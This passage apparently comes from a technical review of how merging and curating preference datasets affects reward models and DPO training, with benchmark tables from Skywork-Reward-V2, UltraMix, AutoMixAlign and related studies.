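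The reward model trained on the harmlessness data in the last row scores below chance on PPE Preference. This could be the same effect that Bai and colleagues found, where models trained only on harmlessness data ranked responses backwards, or the labels on the red-teaming pairs could be reversed. The benchmark scores can't distinguish these explanations, but checking a few pairs by hand would.

Each row describes a finished dataset, so none shows what one source adds to another. The closest thing to a test of this is a pair of datasets from the research group RLHFlow that, judging by their names, are the same mixture with and without safety data.

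| Benchmark | Without safety data | With safety data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 64.4 | 73.5 | +9.1 |
| RewardBench | 79.2 | 84.9 | +5.7 |
| RMB | 63.4 | 66.8 | +3.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 61.4 | 64.4 | +3.0 |
| PPE Preference | 65.8 | 66.2 | +0.4 |
| PPE Correctness | 63.4 | 62.6 | −0.8 |
| JudgeBench | 65.7 | 63.6 | −2.1 |

Scores rose on all four benchmarks that include safety questions. Scores on the other three, which test agreement with human votes or factual and technical correctness, hardly changed or fell slightly. We would expect this pattern if adding the new source improved performance on its own objective and interfered little with the others. The 2.1-point drop on JudgeBench could be mild interference or noise, and it would take repeated runs to tell which. The mean score rose from 66.2 to 68.9, but the size of that gain depends on how many of the seven benchmarks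 test safety.

### Scale and curation in Skywork-Reward-V2

Merging may help so little because the added pairs are redundant or because the labels contradict each other. Skywork-Reward-V2 provides the best evidence on this question. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained their main models on the 26 million that remained after curation. They removed duplicates and pairs whose prompts overlapped with the benchmarks, then curated the data in two stages.

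The first stage started from the 80,000 Skywork-Reward pairs and ran for eight rounds, accumulating about a million pairs. Each round went as follows:

1. Language models describe each pair by task type, objectivity, controversy and the qualities a good answer should have, and write a short labeling guideline for it.
2. Human annotators check a portion of the pairs against these descriptions, with search engines and AI assistants to help, and make the final judgment themselves. These become the "gold" labels.
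3. The researchers train a reward model on the machine-labeled "silver" pairs and test it on the gold ones.
4. They retrieve new pairs that resemble those the reward model handles badly. A gold pair that it gets wrong brings in up to eight similar pairs. One that it gets right with probability p brings in 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a probability of 0.7 brings in three.
5. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples in the prompt, and the researchers combine their verdicts.

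The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. Language models judged a pair again only if the best reward model from the first stage disagreed with its original label. The second stage also used a separate reward model trained only on human-verified labels. A pair passed this additional check if its original label agreed with that model and with either the language models or the best first-stage model.

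To separate the effect of scale from that of curation, the researchers trained reward models after each round on different versions of the accumulated data, using an early collection of 16 million preference pairs. The scores are benchmark averages.

| Round | Original labels, no filtering | Filtered | Filtered, plus discarded pairs with labels flipped | Filtered without human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
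| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 |

The unfiltered column measures the effect of scale, and it rises by only 2.2 points over eight rounds. Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage produced no improvement over the starting model. Filtering leaves fewer pairs but adds 6.8 points by round eight, so the problem wasn't a shortage of data.

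Returning the discarded pairs to training with their labels flipped raised the score by another 4 points. The first and third versions therefore contain much of the same text, but their scores differ by 10.8 points. The problem with the merged data was its labels. If the discarded responses had been useless or off-topic, reversing their labels wouldn't have helped.

Human checks on the second stage support this. People agreed with the original label on 86 percent of the pairs that the filter kept, and with the reversed label on 92 percent of those that it flipped. If these rates held for all 26 million kept pairs and all 14 million discarded ones, about 41 percent of the original labels would contradict human judgment. This is a rough extrapolation, and the researchers caution that not every discarded pair is wrong. But at an error rate near that, contradictory labels would pull many margins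 toward zero, and adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't fix that.

Most of the improvement came from human guidance. In an experiment on the first round alone, filtering with language models raised the score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The gain also depended on what annotators had to work with. Those who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points with the descriptions and guidelines, and 3.2 with search and other tools.

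Curation on this scale replaces about 40 ways of deciding which response is better with something close to one, so the result is more a relabeling of the sources' text than a successful merger of the sources. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidelines may not capture minority preferences, and they estimate that about a quarter of the pairs involve medium or high controversy. On those pairs, some of the labels that the filter discarded or reversed may have reflected legitimate disagreement.

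The experiment also treats the 40 sources as one block, so it doesn't show which of them conflicted, or whether dropping two or three bad ones would have achieved most of the gain. Measures that compare datasets, and methods that learn a weight for each source, are meant to answer these questions with less compute than retraining without each source in turn.

RewardBench 2 provides the most detailed evaluation of the final models. A reward model must pick the best of several responses to new human-written prompts, and scores average about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The table compares the 2024 Skywork model with its successor, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

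| RewardBench 2 category | Skywork-Reward (2024) | Skywork-Reward-V2, 26 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 69.9 | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction-following | 42.5 | 66.2 |
| Mathematics | 62.8 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| Ties (several equally good answers) | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Average | 73.1 | 84.1 |

Every category improved, including safety, although information-seeking and coding prompts make up more than 70 percent of the merged data. An experimental version that also trained on flipped pairs reached 86.5. The best earlier model in the paper's 2025 comparison, a 72-billion-parameter system that checks responses against written criteria, scored 82.1. A large, varied pool with consistent labels can raise all six scores together. The researchers didn't train a specialist on only the curated safety or mathematics pairs, so we don't know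 whether one would have scored higher still.

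## When does pooling help or harm direct preference optimization?

Pooling has helped DPO when developers filtered the pairs and controlled how much each source contributed, and has done harm when they merged sources as they were. Eight models trained on UltraMix, a filtered merge of five datasets, scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher on average than they did when trained on the best of the five alone. A model trained on a plain merge of chat and coding pairs did worse on one coding test than it had before training, and worse than models trained on either source alone.

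### Five datasets trained separately

In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built UltraMix from five public datasets. They first ran DPO on each dataset alone, starting from versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B trained on the same example answers. They averaged scores across 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction-following, mathematics and code.

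| Training data | Size | Contents | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | A pool of more than seven datasets, including UltraFeedback | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO mix | 44,218 pairs | A pool of highly scored pairs, 29 percent of them mathematics | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | Responses scored by GPT-4 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
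| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Responses rated by people | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Working code against the same code with bugs inserted | 50.16 | 58.11 |

The best "single" dataset is therefore already a pool. It also had the most training, because each run made one pass over its data in batches of 128, which meant about 2,100 updates for TuluDPO and about 80 for HelpSteer2. The ranking thus reflects dataset size as well as quality. None of the benchmarks tests safety or open-ended conversation, so the scores can't show a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

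The coding dataset had very different side effects on the two models. HumanEval tests programming, and the other three benchmarks here cover science questions and common sense.

| Benchmark | Llama before | Llama after coding pairs | Qwen before | Qwen after coding pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 57.93 | 70.68 | 72.66 | 84.54 |
| ARC-C | 54.95 | 45.05 | 59.22 | 59.56 |
| HellaSwag | 60.41 | 53.38 | 60.85 | 61.22 |
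| WinoGrande | 76.40 | 69.93 | 73.17 | 70.48 |

Both models gained about 12 points in programming. Llama lost almost 10 points on ARC-C, while Qwen lost nothing there and dropped only 2.7 points on WinoGrande. The two runs used the same data and training settings, so the damage depended on the model. In six other models that Djuhera and colleagues tested, the change on ARC-C ranged from a loss of 5 points to a slight gain.

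Each model trained on only one source, so these drops aren't interference. They do show the risk of rejecting a source based on its effect when used alone. About 13,800 of the coding pairs are in UltraMix, where they make up 7 percent of the data, and Llama scored 58.70 on ARC-C after training on that mixture, above its starting score.

### How UltraMix was built

Djuhera and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label each prompt by task, difficulty and quality. They scored the responses with FsfairX, one of the reward models trained on Preference-700K. The selection then went as follows:

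1. Keep a pair if its prompt is good or excellent and harder than "very easy", and if FsfairX scores the chosen response above the rejected one.
2. Within each dataset, drop the pairs whose chosen responses score in the bottom quarter. For the coding dataset, keep only the top fifth, so that code doesn't dominate.
3. Where several pairs share a prompt, keep the one whose chosen response scores highest. This left about 170,000 pairs.
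4. Add 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs that FsfairX ranks in the labeled order, for a total of 187,000.
5. Add 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high-scoring chosen responses, accepting prompts of average quality. This produced the final 190,000 pairs.

FsfairX's rankings matched the original labels on only 70 to 80 percent of pairs in the four general datasets. Djuhera and colleagues regard the rest as pairs labeled in the wrong order, but some must be errors by FsfairX. FsfairX was also trained on UltraFeedback, so its rankings aren't an independent check of that dataset. Still, removing the mismatched pairs raised the benchmark average for all five datasets on both models, by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

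The direction of the score difference mattered more than its size. In a separate test on HelpSteer3, keeping only the pairs that FsfairX ranked in the same order as the labels raised Llama's average by 0.7 points, while keeping only those with the largest score differences lowered it by 1.1 points.

The next table compares the three versions of UltraMix with TuluDPO and with partly filtered mixes. "Reward check" means that FsfairX must score the chosen response higher than the rejected one.

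| Training data | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO, reward check only | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| Five-source mix, reward check only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Five-source mix, prompt-quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Five-source mix, quality and task steps, no reward check | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 |
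| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final version beats TuluDPO by 2.1 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen, with 30 percent fewer pairs. It also wins on the other six models. Djuhera and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, but random variation between runs is unlikely to favor the same dataset eight times out of eight. A more serious concern is that they chose the additions in steps 4 and 5 after seeing which benchmarks the first version did poorly on, then evaluated the final version on those same benchmarks.

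The effect of the last 3,000 pairs is also unclear. Djuhera and colleagues credit them with improvements on nearly every benchmark. But going by the reported shares of each source, the number of UltraFeedback pairs fell from about 17,200 to 8,400 in the same step. Removing duplicates could have replaced UltraFeedback pairs with TuluDPO pairs for the same prompts, in which case the last two versions differ by much more than 3,000 additions.

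### Did merging or filtering produce the gain?

The experiments don't show how much of UltraMix's gain comes from filtering and how much from mixing, because they include neither a plain union of the five datasets nor a run that applies the whole recipe to TuluDPO alone. The second control would be especially useful, since 81 percent of UltraMix comes from TuluDPO. The reward check alone accounts for 1.0 of the 2.1 points gained on Llama and 0.9 of the 2.5 on Qwen. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, it accounts for nearly all of Qwen's improvement. TuluDPO scored 43.13, TuluDPO with the reward check scored 49.38, and UltraMix scored 49.55.

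The closest substitute for a plain union is the five-source mix with only the reward check. It scored 3.2 points below TuluDPO with the same check on Llama, and 2.7 points below on Qwen. Comparing the mix with training on each of the five datasets alone, after the same check, gives an even clearer sign of interference.

| Test and model | Starting model | Five datasets trained separately | Five-source mix |
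|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama | 76.19 | 76.44 to 81.83 | 74.97 |
| GSM8K, Qwen | 71.27 | 72.86 to 78.18 | 70.13 |
| HumanEval, Llama | 57.93 | 61.91 to 70.24 | 59.05 |
| HumanEval, Qwen | 72.66 | 78.66 to 84.13 | 73.66 |

The mix scored below all five specialists in every row, so its scores can't be an ordinary compromise between theirs. On GSM8K it also scored below the starting model. Djuhera and colleagues conclude from these runs that their filters work only in combination. Judging by the same scores, though, merging the sources seems to have done harm that the other steps then repaired. They don't report the size or composition of this mix. Without the special cutoff for code, it may have contained far more coding pairs than UltraMix, which could explain the mathematics scores but is unlikely to explain the programming scores.

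The final UltraMix reversed most of these losses. Llama trained on it scored 82.48 on GSM8K and Qwen scored 82.70, both higher than with any single dataset. On HumanEval, UltraMix came within 2.3 points of the coding specialist on both models, with about a quarter as many coding pairs.

### A pool that scored below both of its sources

Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, compared pools directly with specialists. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with DPO on three combinations of sources:

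- **Chat and code:** Chatbot Arena votes with CodeUltraFeedback, a set of coding answers compared by an AI judge.
- **Helpfulness and safety:** UltraFeedback with the harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF.
- **Chat, code and safety:** Chatbot Arena, CodeUltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF.

For each combination, they tried plain pooling, which samples sources in proportion to their size, and equal sampling, which draws from each source equally often. The table shows the results for chat and code, with and without safety data. MBPP and HumanEval are programming tests in which a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works. IFEval tests whether answers follow checkable instructions.

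| Training data | MBPP | HumanEval | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.90 | 50.46 | 35.30 | 8.64 |
| Chat alone | 44.60 | 50.61 | 43.44 | 16.05 |
| Code alone | 52.16 | 57.32 | 35.86 | 9.93 |
| Safety alone | 48.56 | 50.61 | 29.02 | 6.66 |
| Chat and code, plain pooling | 37.77 | 47.82 | 39.74 | 15.23 |
| Chat and code, equal sampling | 36.33 | 51.83 | 42.51 | 11.20 |
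| Chat, code and safety, plain pooling | 50.00 | 54.88 | 38.63 | 11.32 |
| Chat, code and safety, equal sampling | 27.70 | 37.80 | 47.50 | 11.78 |

Pooling chat and code cut the MBPP score to 37.77, which is 14.4 points below the coding specialist, 6.8 below the chat specialist and 12.1 below the starting model. A shortage of coding data can't easily explain the drop. The specialists and the plain pooled model all trained for up to three passes over their data, so the pooled model trained on the coding pairs about as often as the coding specialist did. The match isn't exact, because Corrado and colleagues kept the earliest checkpoint whose accuracy on held-out pairs was close to the best, and that checkpoint could come at a different point in each run.

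They evaluated only one model per method and combination, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Almost all the MBPP scores are multiples of 1/278, which suggests a test of 278 problems and a standard error of about 3 points per score from the choice of problems. The gap between the pool and the chat specialist could therefore be partly luck, although equal sampling produced a similarly low score. The gap between the pool and the coding specialist is too large to be test noise alone. The damage was smaller on the other programming test, HumanEval, where the same pool scored only 2.6 points below the starting model.

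These results also count against the idea that pooling becomes safer as models grow. Sasaki and Sato measured gradient overlaps in two small models, and under DPO the overlap between HH-RLHF's helpful pairs and UltraFeedback fell from 1.91 in the smaller model to 0.852 in the larger one. That drop would favor larger models if small overlaps meant little interference, but the far larger Zephyr-7B still lost a quarter of its MBPP score.

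### Why testing sources in pairs is not enough

Adding safety data to the chat and code pool raised the MBPP score from 37.77 to 50.00 under plain pooling but lowered it from 36.33 to 27.70 under equal sampling. Safety training alone had barely changed the starting model's score, so neither the safety specialist's result nor the two-source pool's predicted the effect of combining all three sources.

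The gradient rule explains when pairwise tests can work. For one small step with mixture weights w_i, the change in A's loss is approximately

ΔL_A ≈ −η Σ_i w_i g_A·g_i

This is a sum of pairwise effects, so a developer who knew every dot product could predict the effect of that step for any set of weights. The prediction fails over a full training run, because training on each source changes the parameters at which the others' gradients are computed. Adding a third source also reduces the first two sources' share of training. Chat and code data that interfere at a ratio of one to one may not interfere at two to one, or when safety pairs make up most of the batch.

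Mixing helpfulness and safety data shows how much the weights matter even with two sources. Plain pooling left the AlpacaEval win rate at 6.90, about the same as the safety specialist (6.66) and far below the UltraFeedback specialist (17.59). Equal sampling raised it to 15.51. Models trained on either mixture gave non-toxic responses more than 99.9 percent of the time on Toxigen, a test of hateful language, so the gain in helpfulness came with almost no loss of safety. Equal sampling was therefore close to ideal for this pair, but it was the worst choice for coding when Corrado and colleagues combined chat, code and safety data.

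Five sources can form ten pairs but 26 combinations of two or more, each with its own range of weights. Testing every combination is impractical, but these results suggest testing the intended mixture at its intended weights before relying on pairwise tests. Each score comes from only one run, so the results don't establish how often such reversals occur.

### The same responses with different labels

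An earlier experiment found a similar drop below both specialists, in safety. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), by researchers at the Montreal institute Mila and at IBM, used BeaverTails, a dataset that labels each response as safe or unsafe and marks the better response in each pair. The researchers made two sources from it. For helpfulness, they chose the better response, which gave 297,394 pairs. For harmlessness, they kept the 46,625 pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, and chose the safe one.

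Both sources use the same responses, so an unsafe response that annotators considered better is chosen in one source and rejected in the other. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models on each source and on both together. They used DPO and, for comparison, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. The table gives a toxicity classifier's scores for the models' responses to prompts designed to provoke toxic text. Higher scores mean less toxic responses.

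| Training data | Mistral-Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | Mistral-Instruct, DPO | Mistral base model, supervised fine-tuning | Mistral base model, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.273 | 1.273 | 1.255 | 1.255 |
| Harmless | 1.981 | 3.520 | 1.863 | −3.701 |
| Helpful | 1.145 | 2.170 | 1.571 | −9.375 |
| Both | 0.991 | −0.025 | 1.239 | −9.419 |

The mixed model has the worst score in every column. The clearest case is Mistral-Instruct with DPO, where training on either source alone reduced toxicity but training on both increased it. We can learn little about mixing under DPO from the base model, because its scores collapsed even when it trained on only one source. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the mixed models differed from the specialists by at most 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. In both DPO comparisons, they scored between the two specialists.

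The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds, which makes this evidence stronger than a single run would, but the results table gives no measure of spread. The toxicity score also seems sensitive to technical choices. These runs used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the model at lower precision. With ordinary LoRA, the harmlessness specialist scored 5.117 instead of 3.520, a difference of about 1.6 points, compared with the 2.2 points between the mixed model and the helpfulness specialist.

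Less exposure to each source explains only part of the result. Every run had 700 steps of 16 pairs, so the mixed model saw fewer pairs from each source than that source's specialist did. This could make the mixed model less safe than the harmlessness specialist, but it can't easily make it more toxic than a model trained on no harmlessness pairs.

The researchers suggest that conflicting responses to similar prompts disrupted training, and that DPO is more sensitive to this than supervised fine-tuning. But disagreement alone should only pull the margins toward zero, which would put the mixed model between the specialists. Likelihood displacement is a more plausible explanation. Razin and colleagues proved that a chosen response can lose more probability when it is also the rejected response in another pair, and this mixture contains many such responses. The lost probability could have shifted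 to text more toxic than either response in the pair. The experiment didn't track these probabilities, so this explanation is untested.

### How AutoMixAlign balances the sources

Corrado and colleagues designed AutoMixAlign to adjust the mixture during training, so that no source falls far behind its own specialist. It works in four steps:

1. Train one specialist on each source with DPO.
2. Record each specialist's loss on every pair in its source.
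3. Train a new model, the generalist, on all the sources, and compare its loss on each pair with the recorded one.
4. As training continues, give more weight to the sources where the generalist is furthest behind.

The comparison in step 3 uses the clipped excess loss. For a pair z from source i, with generalist parameters θ and specialist parameters θ_i, it is

E_i(θ, z) = max{ L(θ, z) − L(θ_i, z), 0 }

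If the specialist's loss on a pair is 0.45 and the generalist's is 0.60, the excess is 0.15. If the generalist's loss is instead 0.30, the excess is zero and the pair has no effect on the update. In ordinary DPO, every pair continues to affect the update because its weight never reaches zero.

The training objective is to make the worst source's average excess as small as possible:

min_θ max_i (1/|D_i|) Σ_{z∈D_i} E_i(θ, z)

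where D_i is the set of pairs in source i. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each source. After each batch it multiplies the weight by the exponential of that source's average excess, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two sources start at 0.5 and have average excesses of 0.15 and 0.05. Their new weights are 0.525 and 0.475. The algorithm finally mixes in a 10 percent share of equal weighting, so that no source disappears.

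There are two ways to use these weights. The reweighting version draws equally from every source and multiplies each source's loss by its weight. The resampling version draws more pairs from the sources with larger weights and counts every drawn pair equally. It also divides a source's measured excess by its sampling weight when updating the weights, to compensate for drawing some sources less often.

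Reweighting wastes computation when most of the weight is on a few sources. Corrado and colleagues combined 10,000 safety pairs with ten copies of 250 coding pairs, treating each copy as a separate source. Reweighting drew only one pair in eleven from the safety data, about 1,136 in a full pass, and the share of non-toxic responses never rose above about 90 percent. Resampling drew increasingly from the safety data, and the share quickly reached almost 100 percent.

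The next table shows average benchmark scores for the three combinations of sources.

| Method | Chat and code | Helpfulness and safety | Chat, code and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| Equal sampling | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |

The improvement of up to 9.42 percent that Corrado and colleagues advertise is the difference in points between reweighting and equal sampling on chat, code and safety, where equal sampling did worst. Across the three comparisons, the better version of AutoMixAlign beats the better of the two simple methods by 6.3, 0.6 and 3.4 points. AutoMixAlign also removed the damage to coding. With chat and code data, both versions scored about 51 on MBPP, close to the coding specialist's 52.16. With safety data added, they scored 54.32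 and 55.76, slightly above the specialist but within the noise of the test.

### Overtraining as a cause of the harm

Further runs by Corrado and colleagues make it possible to separate the effect of clipping from the effect of adaptive sampling. These are the MBPP scores for chat, code and safety:

| Sampling | Ordinary DPO loss | Clipped excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.70 | 52.16 |
| Adaptive | 48.56 | 55.76 |

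Clipping alone recovered 24.5 points without changing how often the model saw each source. It only ends training on pairs that the generalist already fits as well as the specialist does, and doesn't remove opposition between gradients. So much of the harm from equal sampling probably came from overtraining on some pairs. Equal sampling makes overtraining likely because it repeats small sources more often than large ones.

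The loss curves support this explanation. In the run with adaptive sampling and no clipping, the generalist's loss on the coding pairs fell below the specialist's within the first half of a pass through the data. Its MBPP score ended below the starting model's, so Corrado and colleagues conclude that it overfitted to those pairs. If they are right, a model trained on pooled data can do badly at coding because it overfits to the coding pairs, and sampling more of them would make the problem worse.

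The case for changing the weights during training is weaker. Corrado and colleagues also trained with weights fixed at the average of those the algorithm had used. The overall score fell from 53.18 to 50.70 with resampling, but only from 54.38 to 54.09 with reweighting. They call adaptive weighting critical, but a difference of 0.3 points from a single run doesn't support that for reweighting. A developer would still need some way to find good fixed weights.

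AutoMixAlign needs twice as many training updates as plain pooling, however many sources there are, because the specialists together make as many passes over the data as the generalist does. Developers can train the specialists in parallel, and the total is still less than three trial runs with different mixtures. Gradient corrections and model merging both avoid this doubling. Corrado and colleagues prove that the resampling version converges to the best worst-case loss, and a 2019 proof by Sagawa and colleagues covers the reweighting version, but both proofs assume a convex loss, which language models don't have.

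The method assumes that one model can match every specialist at once, which is impossible when sources label the same responses in opposite ways, as in BeaverTails. Each specialist can bring its loss on such a pair close to zero, but the generalist can't bring both losses below 0.693, because lowering one raises the other. Its excess loss over the specialists on these pairs therefore never disappears. If such pairs dominate both sources, the algorithm settles near a margin of zero and gives each source equal influence regardless of its size. That protects a small safety source from a much larger helpfulness source, but it would equally protect a small source whose labels are wrong.

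## Does it matter who wrote and who judged the responses?

Who wrote the responses has mattered a great deal in some experiments, especially in safety training, while the choice of AI judge has mattered much less. In one test, five AI judges labeled the same responses, and the resulting models' average scores differed by at most 0.7 points. In another, the success rate of jailbreaks rose by 2 to 29 points when researchers kept the same judge but replaced a model's own responses with responses from a pool of six models.

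The author here is the model or person that wrote a response. The judge is the person, model or fixed rule that picks the preferred response. Many studies change both at once, so their results don't show which change mattered.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs with one judge

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, varied who wrote the responses while keeping the same judge. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI. The off-policy pairs used responses that came with UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. For the on-policy pairs, they sampled several responses from the model being trained and kept the best and the worst. A single reward model with 27 billion parameters labeled both kinds of pairs.

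The mixed runs drew half of their pairs from each type. Every run made one pass over the same number of pairs. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model and prompts | Before training | Off-policy | On-policy | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.52 | 14.23 | 15.17 | 20.64 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.52 | 14.74 | 15.26 | 21.11 |
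| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.36 | 27.87 | 27.28 | 29.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.36 | 24.81 | 25.09 | 29.12 |

The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 6.03 points over the single types, but that matches only the Tulu model. The average for Llama is 3.0. The mix beat the better single type by 1.5 to 5.9 points. Extra data can't explain the gain, because the mix had half as many pairs of each type as the models trained on a single type had. When Li and Khashabi varied the ratio and kept the total fixed, equal shares worked best for both models.

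The mix also led on the average of eight other benchmarks, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. About half of the 1.1-point lead comes from MMLU, where the Tulu model's score fell from 63.7 to below 59 after training on UltraFeedback prompts with either type alone, but stayed at 63.6 with the mix. The HelpSteer2 runs show no such drop, so the drop may be a problem with the two single-type UltraFeedback runs rather than something that mixing reliably prevents.

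Li and Khashabi attribute the gain to on-policy and off-policy pairs having different strengths. With Llama, on-policy pairs beat off-policy pairs by 5.7 points on AlpacaEval's math prompts and 7.0 on coding, but lost by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. This evidence is weaker than the overall result because AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are split into 16 categories, or about 50 per category. A win rate near 30 percent on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 6 points. The math score also reflects a judge's preferences rather than the number of correct answers.

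Variety alone didn't produce the gain. Li and Khashabi also tried to vary Llama's own responses, either by sampling at higher temperatures, which makes the wording more random, or by asking for answers unlike its earlier ones. Win rates were between 21.4 and 26.9, and the reward model rated these responses far below those in the mix.

### Adding sources in Tulu 3

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports a similar benefit, although only one response in each of its on-policy pairs comes from the model being trained, and the other comes from a pool of models. GPT-4o rated the responses on the four UltraFeedback aspects. The developers labeled the response with the highest average rating as chosen and a random lower-rated one as rejected. On the same prompts, including on-policy pairs gave a higher average benchmark score than using off-policy pairs alone. In the final dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model,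 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs are on-policy.

The developers also compared 14 mixtures of prompt sources. Average scores ranged only from 60.5 to 62.3, and two entries that appear to list the same sources differ by a full point, so the ranking of similar mixtures is not very informative. Adding new prompts seemed to matter more than adding new pairs for existing prompts. The average score hardly changed when the developers expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining responses to the same prompts.

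Synthetic math pairs and coding pairs didn't raise the scores they targeted and slightly lowered the average. Instruction-following pairs worked better. To make them, GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and a response to the rewritten prompt became the rejected response to the original. The label therefore depends on whether the response meets the constraint, not on which author is usually better.

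### A stronger author against a weaker one

The simplest way to label pairs without a judge is to prefer the response from the larger of two models. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this works because the model being trained learns from the difference between the two responses, even when neither is better than what it already writes.

An experiment with bold headings illustrates the idea. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But DPO training to prefer responses with three headings over those with two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to favor more headings and went far beyond the number in the examples.

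In a larger test, they trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 57.5 on 11 benchmarks, about the same as Tulu-3-8B-SFT's 57.2 before this training. The training raised Tulu's average to 63.4. Training on the official Tulu 3 preference data, which used responses from much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave an average of 63.0.

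Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The trained model's scores rose with the quality gap between the paired models until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Two pairings made the trained model worse than before training. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32-billion or 14-billion model wrote the rejected ones. Both the chosen and the rejected responses became less probable in these runs, as in likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that the training was suppressing good behavior, since even the rejected responses were better than the trained model's own.

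*Olmo 3* (2025) used this method for its reasoning model, with 200,000 prompts and with responses from Qwen3 32B preferred over those from Qwen3 0.6B. Further supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's responses lowered performance. After DPO on the pairs, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model improved from 66.2 to 70.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, but its IFEval score dropped from 83.9 to 80.6.

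DPO can also amplify unwanted differences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models can learn a tendency to agree with users from preference data on neutral subjects, and its tests include pairs made by this method.

### When the author predicts the label

If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, anything that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how strong this cue is. Let p_c be the share of the chosen author's responses that have some feature, such as bullet points, and p_r the share for the rejected author. If the two authors write independently, a guess based on that feature alone finds the chosen response with accuracy

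Acc = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

where ties count as half. If the stronger model uses bullet points in 80 percent of its responses and the weaker one in 30 percent, the accuracy is 75 percent. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce it. But suppose that a judge prefers the weaker model's response in 20 percent of pairs, for reasons unrelated to bullet points. The average difference falls from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the accuracy to 65 percent. Drawing on many authors weakens the cue in the same way, unless the better authors share the feature.

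Such a cue may not show up in an average over the whole dataset. For example, the stronger author might use more bullet points in math and fewer in conversation, so the overall difference is zero. A model that takes the prompt as input can still exploit both patterns.

To test the effect, Curci and colleagues started from a dataset built for OLMo 2, in which many models wrote the responses and an AI judged them. They kept the prompts but replaced every pair of responses with a preferred one from Qwen3-4B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. Training on the original dataset raised the scores of six models by 2.2 points on average, while training on the replacement lowered them by 0.4. They also tried four other pairs of models to write the responses, testing each on some of the six, and the resulting datasets also did much worse than the original on average.

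The replacement pairs contained the predicted cues. The chosen response was longer in 82 percent of the Qwen3 pairs, compared with 55 percent of the original ones. Length was a poor cue for the OLMo 2 author pairs, but formatting still distinguished the authors. On grade-school math problems, a simple classifier using only 11 formatting features scored 83 percent for one author pair and 100 percent for another, where chance is 50. Curci and colleagues didn't remove these features and retrain, so the link between the features and the poor results is a correlation.

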